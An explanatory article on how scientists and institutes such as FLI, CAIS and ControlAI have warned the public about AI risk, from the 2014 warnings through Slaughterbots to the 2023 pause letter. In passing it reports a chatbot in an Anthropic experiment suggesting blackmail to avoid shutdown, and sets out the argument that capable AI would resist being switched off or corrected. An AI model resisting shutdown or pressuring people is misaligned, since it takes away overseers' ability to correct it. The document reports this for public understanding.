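# How scientists and non-profit institutes explain AI risk to the public

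## Who warns the public about AI, and of what?

Governments, companies and journalists all help explain to the public how artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm. Since about 2014, a small number of well-known scientists and non-profit institutes have done much to warn the public of the gravest possibility, that AI could cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's power over its own future. Researchers call a danger of this size an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2002 to cover any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. That includes a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

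### The central claim

The warning is that AI may come to exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks, that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system does what people want, and that a failure could be impossible to undo. AI at that level is known as superintelligence.

The British campaign group ControlAI summarizes the risk for newcomers on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*. It says that superintelligent AI could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to contain or control it, and that building it anywhere could cause human extinction. ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, whereas most researchers define it by ability. The difference matters because a very able system might still have little power, so a definition by power assumes part of what the argument has to establish.

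The main international review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), is cautious about how far and how soon AI will advance. It drew on more than 100 experts under a mandate from the countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the course of progress up to 2030 is uncertain, though current trends point to continued improvement, and leading systems can fail at simple tasks while excelling at difficult ones.

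The problem of control arises because engineers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They adjust a system repeatedly until its outputs score well on some measure of success, which may differ from what they had in mind. Similarly, a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish may find that they hang up on difficult customers. A manager can notice that and change the pay scheme. The worry about superintelligence is that people might neither notice the same kind of fault nor be able to correct it. *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, contrasts the dramatic progress of AI with the many basic safety problems that remain unsolved.

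An AI failure could be irreversible if the system kept people from correcting it. Most technologies improve through accidents: a bridge falls, investigators find out why, and engineers build the next one better. But a highly capable AI system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend could not achieve that goal if it were switched off, so it would have a reason to prevent this, almost whatever the goal was. Many researchers expect that a superintelligent machine would therefore resist attempts to disable it or change its goals. The computer scientist Yann LeCun disagrees, arguing that such machines will have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation. Defenders of the argument reply that it does not depend on such a desire, because staying on would help a machine achieve its other goals. This reply seems right, but only for systems that pursue goals with some persistence across situations.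 How far future systems will do so depends partly on how people design them.

Specialists call this outcome "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as advanced AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear path for people to regain it. This could happen without a machine uprising, for example if people deliberately released highly autonomous systems, or if AI systems gradually accumulated economic, cultural and governmental influence until no one could take it back. According to the same document, evidence is growing that AI systems have some of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but their current capabilities are still insufficient to cause one.

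The central claim is about systems that do not exist yet, and the evidence for it is indirect. Most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). They argue that the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. The first objection is mainly about timing, but the second, if correct, would count against the warning no matter when the danger is predicted to arrive.

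### Misuse and present harms

News stories about loss of control, in which an AI system does something that nobody responsible for it wanted, often cover two other kinds of danger as well. One is misuse, in which the system does what its user wants and the user wants to do harm, such as a fraudster cloning a voice or an attacker seeking help to make a biological weapon. The other is harm that AI already causes, including biased decisions about loans or jobs, deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio), and damage to vulnerable users of chatbots.

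The categories overlap. Using a deepfake for blackmail is both misuse and a present harm, while an engineered pandemic would be misuse on a catastrophic scale. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues instead sort the risks by source into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. They cover loss of control and ordinary unreliability in the same chapter because both are malfunctions.

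Present harms have an advantage in public communication because people can document them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on model tests, expert assessments, and incident records that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collected up to the end of August 2026. It identifies crime and other misuse, damage to the reliability of information, and risks to critical systems as already more pronounced than other risks. Incident records cannot settle the argument about existential risk in either direction, because they only cover what has already gone wrong and the warnings are about something that has not happened.

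The institutes also warn about dangers other than extinction, so the public may well hear about several quite different dangers from one organisation. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists a campaign against deepfakes, which ran from December 2023 to June 2024, alongside its work on superintelligence.

### The institutes

The oldest of these organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote mainly for other researchers. It was founded under another name to speed up AI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to fear what advanced systems might do, and the institute turned to studying how to make them safe. It announced only in January 2024 that policy and public communication had become its priorities. Several of the newer groups have tried to persuade the public and lawmakers from the start.

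| Organisation | Active | Aim | Main way of reaching the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley | Since 2000 | An international halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans | Books and essays, above all *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | 2005 to 2024 | Research on humanity's long-term prospects | Books by its researchers, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) |
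| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | Since 2012 | Research on threats to human survival from technology | Academic work and the standing of its founders |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), Cambridge | Since 2016 | Making the best of AI's opportunities | Research across philosophy, computing and social science |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI), United States | Since 2014 | Steering powerful technologies away from extreme risks | Open letters, films, advertising, a podcast |
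| Center for AI Safety (CAIS), San Francisco | Since 2022 | Reducing AI risks to society as a whole | Its 2023 statement on extinction risk, courses |
| ControlAI, London | Since 2023 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Videos with online creators, press work, appeals to contact lawmakers |
| PauseAI, Utrecht | Since 2023 | A pause in training the most powerful general AI systems | Street protests and volunteers |
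| Seismic Foundation, United States | Since 2025 | Making AI risk a public priority | Opinion research and media campaigns |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the widest remit of the campaigning groups. Its *About us* page describes AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons as technologies that could either greatly improve life or threaten it. FLI's output is just as varied. Its *Communications* page lists a podcast with more than 140 episodes, prizes for creative work about superintelligence, funding for online creators, and two short films about autonomous weapons with more than 75 million views between them.

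The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives the public a smaller share of its attention. Its *About us* lists public awareness as one activity under advocacy, alongside technical research and the training of new researchers. ControlAI is almost purely a campaign organisation. According to its *About Us*, its staff draft bills, seek press coverage and make videos, and in the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may make lobbying its main activity. The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, a press release for one of its surveys, describes the foundation's method as using media and data to raise awareness and encourage action.

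Counting these organisations would overstate how many independent judgements support the warning. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* lists CSER's founders as the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn also helped to found FLI, which was among the larger funders of FHI.

### The scientists

Five scientists often appear among those warning the public about AI. Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist who died in 2018, was the most famous of them and worked furthest from AI research. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook in the field. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is founder and chair of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), according to its *Our people* page.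 Geoffrey Hinton did foundational work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun, and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

The best-known critics object for different reasons. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks the reasoning about superintelligence is mistaken. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, co-wrote with others a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They object chiefly to the priorities, and want attention on the people whom AI and its makers harm now. Evidence that AI was becoming more capable and harder to control would bear directly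 on LeCun's objection but much less on theirs.

### Framing, concern and salience

Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to put first, and in what words. Shoppers tend to think better of mince labelled 75 per cent lean than of the same mince labelled 25 per cent fat. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, gave an example from his own work at an event that The Philadelphia Inquirer covered. He had made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He said the video flopped at first, but reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper. This is one creator's account of one video, and view counts don't show whether viewers changed their opinions.

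Concern is how worried people say they are when a survey asks them about an issue. Salience is how highly people rank an issue's importance against others, or whether they name it unprompted. Many adults will say they worry about eating too much salt if asked about it, but hardly any will bring it up when asked what is on their minds this month. They may mention the rent or a sick parent instead.

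Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that about 60 per cent of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, yet respondents in five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. They argue that this gap matters for policy because elites and institutions largely decide an issue when its salience, the importance the public gives it, is low. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which aims to raise AI's salience, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The distinction between concern and salience is nonetheless standard in public opinion research.

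### Letters, books, campaigns and resignations

An open letter makes a public demand or claim, and its weight comes from who signs it. It is short enough for a news story, so it reaches journalists and politicians first and the public through them. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed the 2023 CAIS statement, a single sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. A signature shows that someone accepts the text but gives little indication of why. Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, and Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, both endorsed a declaration on AI that FLI organised in 2026, and the Inquirer noted that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

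Far fewer people will read a book than a letter, but those who do can test the whole argument for themselves. A book's credibility therefore rests more on its reasoning than a letter's does, although a famous author helps. A book can also lead a reader to act. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, became worried after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and in May 2023 he put his job as a chief executive on hold to found PauseAI.

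Campaigns aim to reach people who have not looked for information about AI risk. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced spending of up to $8 million to reach Americans already feeling AI's effects, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Few viewers will know or care which professors endorse an advertisement. They judge it by whether it fits their experience and whether they trust the person on screen, which is one reason campaigners work with online creators who already have a following.

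People who leave an AI company over safety can be persuasive because they have seen the work at first hand and given up a good salary. The public also has less reason to suspect them of promoting an employer's product. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and the news reached people who had never heard of neural networks. Resigning is evidence that someone is sincere, but it is harder for outsiders to judge whether they are right, especially when the warning rests on confidential work that outsiders cannot inspect.

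## How did the warnings first reach a general audience?

Decades before any institute took up the subject, scientists warned that machines might escape human control. In 1951 Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory behind the modern computer, told an audience that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of feedback and control in machines, argued in the journal *Science* in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure it has the right purpose. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs an even cleverer one, which then does the same. Wiener and Good wrote mainly for specialists. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun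 Microsystems, reached a much wider readership in 2000 with a *Wired* magazine article about the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. People argued about it for months, but no lasting public campaign followed.

### The warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published an article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics. The occasion was the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, starring Johnny Depp, which was then in cinemas. The four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was tempting but might be the worst mistake in history. The headline, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, named only Hawking, although Russell was the only one of the four whose field was AI.

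The article began with autonomous weapons, then covered jobs and finally machines that repeatedly improve their own design, an idea it credited to Good. It argued that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can. It compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and merely promise to leave the lights on. It said that little serious research was under way outside four non-profit institutes, including FLI. Tegmark helped to found FLI that same month, but the newspaper's note about the authors did not mention this.

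Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed that summer. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl chick and raise it as their servant, but put off working out how to tame an owl until they have one. Bostrom first reasons that once machines match human ability they might surpass it quickly, perhaps too quickly for people to respond. He then argues that intelligence and goals are separate, so a machine could be brilliant at planning and still pursue a worthless goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible. On this account, a machine could be dangerous without malice or consciousness. The book unexpectedly became a bestseller, despite being dense and full of qualifications.

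Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped bring the warnings to a general audience. He recommended the book in August, according to City AM's *Elon Musk*. On 24 October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He also suggested some regulatory oversight and likened AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. TIME used that comparison in the headline of its report on the speech, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014). City AM's report began with Musk's supposed worry about "a Terminator-style end to humanity", a reference to the films in which a computer network called Skynet sends killer robots against mankind.

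Hawking's best-known remark came on 2 December, after the BBC asked him about a new version of the system he used to speak, which contained a simple form of AI. He said that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful, but that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) likened Hawking's scenario to the Terminator films.

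Within six weeks, two of the most famous people in the world had each given the press a quotable sentence about the end of humanity. Critics soon stressed that neither of them did AI research, but their fame got general news coverage for an idea that Good had published almost fifty years earlier.

### The Puerto Rico meeting

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wanted the support of people who built AI, and it approached them in private. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a meeting in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with no journalists present and a rule against sharing participants' statements without their permission. These conditions were meant to let people speak candidly, so that a researcher at Google could speculate about machines taking over, or call the idea silly, without being quoted in the press. Tallinn, FLI and the Cambridge centre CSER paid for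 the event and helped to run it. The eleven-member scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft.

The organisers built up slowly to the most contentious subject, an intelligence explosion. Participants spent the first full day on an overview and on the economy. The next morning they discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive, and the organisers asked them to save questions about its goals and ethics for later. At four that afternoon, they reached a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", where Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke. They discussed law and liability on the last morning.

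The meeting led to a research agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which turned a vague worry into problems that computer scientists could work on. Verification, for example, means proving that a system meets its specification, validity means that the specification captures what people want, and control means that people can still correct the system once it is running. These problems matter for self-driving cars as well as for superintelligence, so researchers could work on them without believing that superintelligence was near, or even possible.

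The open letter that introduced the agenda worked in the same way. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it. Hinton and Bengio signed, years before either became known for warning the public. So did LeCun and Yudkowsky, who hold opposite views of superintelligence, and the text had to be mild for both of them to accept it. FLI now had a public list of leading AI researchers who agreed that safety was a proper subject for research, but the list could not show how many of them feared extinction.

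### The letter and its headlines

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is a few paragraphs long. The signatories spend much of it praising progress in speech recognition, translation and similar tasks, and they call the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They recommend "expanded research" to make AI robust and beneficial. They never use the words "risk", "danger", "extinction" or "superintelligence". The closest they come to a warning is mentioning "potential pitfalls" and requiring that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

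The BBC headlined its story *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, which is close to the reverse of what the signatories recommended. The story itself was more accurate, but the reporter added Hawking's remark from December under the subheading "Rampant AI", where readers could easily take it for part of the letter. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), on the technology site CNET, began with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though it put this decades away. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (2015) appeared under a picture of the Terminator. Even a sober agency report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), carried a photograph of a humanoid robot, although the letter is about software of every kind and mentions walking machines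 only in passing.

Some of the people behind the letter were dismayed by the coverage. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, told the magazine Popular Science that the letter aimed to present AI researchers as responsible people, and she was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. Selman told the same magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria. He was more concerned about systems that reach a goal in an unexpected way, such as a mortgage lender's software that breaks privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) said that many journalists were lying to their readers. It noted that the BBC and CNET had relied on Musk and Hawking and had not quoted anyone who helped write the letter.

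Popular Science soon added a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence, after Musk spoke of civilisation failing to recover and announced a research donation that FLI would distribute. The headlines misreported the letter, but they were fairly close to what worried some of its organisers. FLI had chosen words that the whole field could sign, and reporters who knew of its larger fears wrote about those instead. An institute that wants both a broad coalition and a frank public warning will keep facing this problem.

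The experts' calm was not always well founded either. Selman doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and suspected that the barriers might be fundamental. Later progress in AI has made that doubt out of date. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, reassured readers in a post that human-level AI was "decades away, or possibly even centuries", but added that people would need the time.

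### From weapons to a bestseller

FLI's second letter of 2015, which researchers presented on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", as one of the people behind it explained in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. Once activated, these weapons choose and attack targets by themselves. Russell (2022) compares them to a chess program, whose programmer starts it but does not decide which pieces it takes. The weapons need neither self-awareness nor ill will. By Russell's count, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed the letter.

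The press widely covered the open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (Pattillo, 2015) listed 1,821 articles in some forty languages, 594 of them in English. Pattillo was an intern at Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban, and the total overstates the coverage because it includes many reprints of the same agency stories and some items that only announced a question-and-answer session with Hawking on Reddit. LiveScience ran the headline "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over", and BuzzFeed wrote that Musk and Hawking wanted to save people "From The Terminators". Such headlines probably led many readers to think the letter warned of a robot revolt, when it had asked governments to stop an arms race between human armies.

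The letter's specific demand also drew opposition, which the January letter had mostly avoided. According to Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, the journalist Evan Ackerman argued that nobody could stop autonomous weapons from appearing, and that it was better to ask whether armed robots might cause fewer casualties than armed humans. The philosopher Jai Galliott called the letter "misguided" and "reckless". General readers could take a side in this policy argument without having a view about superintelligence.

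In January 2017 FLI held a second large meeting, five days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. Participants drafted principles for AI, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. These finally brought the graver language into a consensus text. One principle calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks, and another would allow superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The participants could not agree on how capable AI might become, so they advised against strong assumptions about any upper limit. California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*. The principles were more useful to officials and companies than to newspaper readers, because they contained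 no single striking claim to remember.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives the number of signatures on each letter. FLI kept the letters open for signing for years, so the totals include many people who signed long after the launch.

| Text | Year | What signatories supported | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter | 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | 11,251 |
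| Autonomous weapons letter | 2015 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons | 34,378 |
| Asilomar principles | 2017 | 23 principles for research, ethics and long-term risk | 5,720 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons pledge | 2018 | Never leaving a decision to kill to a machine | 5,218 |

Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, published in August 2017, brought the subject to people who would never have finished Bostrom's book. The title refers to three stages of life. Bacteria can change their bodies and behaviour only by evolving, humans can also learn, and a third kind of life could redesign its body as well as its mind. Tegmark starts with a short story in which a secret team builds an AI, lets it earn a fortune by doing online piecework and making films, and ends up running the world. Later he describes a dozen possible futures, some of them pleasant, and asks readers which they would want. Readers could answer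 that without any expertise, and without first following an argument like Bostrom's about what could go wrong. Tegmark also lists common myths about AI and tells how FLI and the Puerto Rico meeting came about. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Barack Obama named it among his favourite books of 2018.

### "Slaughterbots"

By then Russell had concluded that the pictures were themselves a problem. He later wrote that The Terminator made the public think autonomous weapons were science fiction, and that the danger was a computer becoming conscious and hating humans. To offer a different picture, he and his colleagues made *Slaughterbots*, with money from FLI and help from a London effects company. The film runs under eight minutes and looks at first like a real product launch.

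In the film's first storyline, an arms manufacturer's chief executive shows an audience a drone that fits in the palm of his hand. It carries a camera, facial recognition and a few grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. He demonstrates it on a dummy, then offers swarms of them for sale as a way to kill only the enemy. In the second storyline, told through news reports and scenes of panic, unknown attackers use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and then student activists at universities in several countries. At the end, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that the film is "more than just speculation", because it shows the result of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist, and that "the window to act is closing fast" (Common Dreams, 2017).

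The film was first shown in Geneva in November 2017, during United Nations talks on such weapons. In *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, Cussins (2017) announced it for FLI as support for a treaty. It had more than two million views within six weeks. FLI put the figure at over 70 million in 2021, and its history page now lists over 100 million across all channels. That is more than its communications page lists for the film and its sequel combined. These figures count views rather than people, but the film clearly reached a far wider audience than any of FLI's letters.

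Russell also reports that many of his AI colleagues thought the film's sales pitch was real, and that stills from the film gradually began to replace the Terminator in press illustrations, as he had hoped. The diplomats were harder to persuade. Russia's ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

### The dispute over the film

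Paul Scharre, a better-informed critic, made the same charge. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda and "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that engineers could build the drone, but argued that the rest of the story depended on four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). Governments would have to mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence could exist, states would have to fail to keep the weapons from terrorists, and terrorists would have to be able to launch large coordinated attacks. He found these questionable at best. He pointed out that armies were already working on ways to shoot down, jam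 or net small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He added that a treaty could not keep crude versions from terrorists, because anyone can buy a hobby drone.

Russell, Tegmark and two FLI colleagues, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn, answered Scharre point by point. Their main argument, quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), was that a rifle needs a soldier, but if a weapon needs no supervision, a few people can launch as many as they can afford. They called this "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". They challenged Scharre's first assumption by citing the Switchblade, a small American drone that carries explosive and was already in mass production. This example shows that armies will buy small exploding drones in quantity, but not that any government would make them to massacre civilians. The Switchblade also relies on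 a soldier to guide it to its target.

Scharre replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because that depends on politics and institutions as much as on engineering. The two sides still disagreed a year later. Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that the real barrier was mass production. He conceded that no agency could catch everyone who built a handful of drones, but said a treaty would stop countries and companies from openly producing swarms. Scharre answered that the bigger the threat became, the more people would invest in countermeasures.

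The case for a ban therefore depends on whether swarms require open, industrial production. If they do, Russell has a good answer to the point about hobby drones, since terrorists could not get thousands of the weapons unless somebody had first made them in a factory. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on national security law, thought they did not. He estimated that $10 million would be enough to set up production, and he considered defences limited and such weapons probably inevitable. If he is right, the film has good reason to frighten people, but the treaty it promotes would not protect them.

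Scharre's complaint that the film misleads is fair on one point in particular, which is that it shows no defence that works, and viewers can't tell from it that specialists disagree about this. Advocates don't have to make their opponents' case, but Russell's appearance at the end lends a scientist's authority to the whole story. His expertise covers the drone, not the behaviour of governments and terrorists.

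The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a sequel in 2021 that included a solution, a treaty along the lines proposed by the Red Cross. In its announcement, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), FLI acknowledged that some had called the first film unrealistic, but said "slaughterbots" had since appeared on the battlefield. The best-known case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate. According to a UN report, it hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Analysts dispute whether it was choosing its own targets at the time. If it was, Russia's ambassador was wrong by more than twenty years. But Scharre had never denied that such a machine was possible, and one side using it against soldiers in a civil war is very different from terrorists killing thousands of students.

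## What did the open letters of 2023 ask for, and what followed?

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, most people who heard a warning about AI could compare it only with films and newspaper stories. After the release, anyone with an internet connection could question an AI system themselves. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, while Microsoft and Google hurried to add chatbots to their search engines. Two open letters followed in the next eleven weeks. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which made no specific demand.

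### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, is about 600 words long. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, and they said governments should impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. They wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

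The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause was not meant to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. It also answered the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It said most researchers accept the total amount of computation used in training as a fair guide to a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, though the letter itself gave no figure.

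The signatories also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, ways to tell real material from synthetic, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. FLI conceded that all this would take longer than six months, so a pause of that length could only have begun the work.

To explain the urgency, the signatories asked four questions. Should we let machines flood our sources of information with propaganda and untruth? Should we automate away all the jobs? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? Someone who thought the last two were science fiction could still sign because of the first two. The footnotes covered a similar range, listing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0* beside the 2021 paper on language models by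 Bender, Gebru and others, who soon objected publicly to the letter.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signatories agreed and said that point was "now."

### The real and false signatures

FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. Everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. The signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari and former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. Bart Selman also signed, although in 2015 he had described FLI's first letter as an attempt to calm the hysteria. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) found Emad Mostaque a more surprising signatory, because he ran Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion.

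Few people at the companies with the most to lose from a pause signed the letter. Three research scientists at DeepMind were among the prominent signatories, but its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, did not sign. Fortune (2023) reported on 30 March that nobody from OpenAI had signed.

The text of FLI's open letter spread on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and pranksters added names to the list of signatories. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that Sam Altman and Bill Gates had appeared at the top, so that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefly seemed to be calling for a halt to his own company's work. Anthony Aguirre of FLI replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. FLI stopped showing new names while its checks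 caught up, and said it had directly verified the ones near the top.

Other false names included China's president, Xi Jinping, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. Yann LeCun had to deny that he had signed. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* quoted him as writing, "I disagree with its premise."

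The pranks reduced the letter's credibility. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell they did not trust any of the list. The early confusion also makes the totals hard to compare. FLI counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May, while two students who studied the letter that spring put the number at over 50,000. The difference is probably names that FLI had not yet checked.

### Why people signed

The genuine signatories disagreed about a great deal. Bengio explained his reasons for signing in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post on his website, and wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. In a later essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but grew more and more impressed within a month or two.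 His main fears in March were that people would use such systems to manipulate voters and that a few companies or countries would gain too much power. He thought it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 itself would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and he pointed out that the letter did not claim this. He also distanced himself from longtermism, the view that today's decisions should give great weight to the far future.

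Bengio signed the letter partly because AI systems had become so good. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher at New York University who had argued heatedly with Bengio in a public debate in 2019, also signed, partly because he thought the systems were still so bad. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus called the letter imperfect and said he did not think language models were close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. He feared them because companies were giving unreliable systems to millions of people with almost no regulation.

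Mostaque signed the letter but wrote on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Musk wanted a pause, but he told a conference in France in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to" it and had wanted to put his view on record, according to Fortune (2023).

Musk's conduct soon made people doubt his motives. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported on 12 July that he had formed a rival AI company, xAI. At the 2026 trial of Musk's case against OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

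Marcus argued that people should judge the letter by its content, not by who wrote it. That is a reasonable rule for weighing arguments but an awkward defence of an open letter. Marcus himself said the real news was how many people who were not natural allies had signed.

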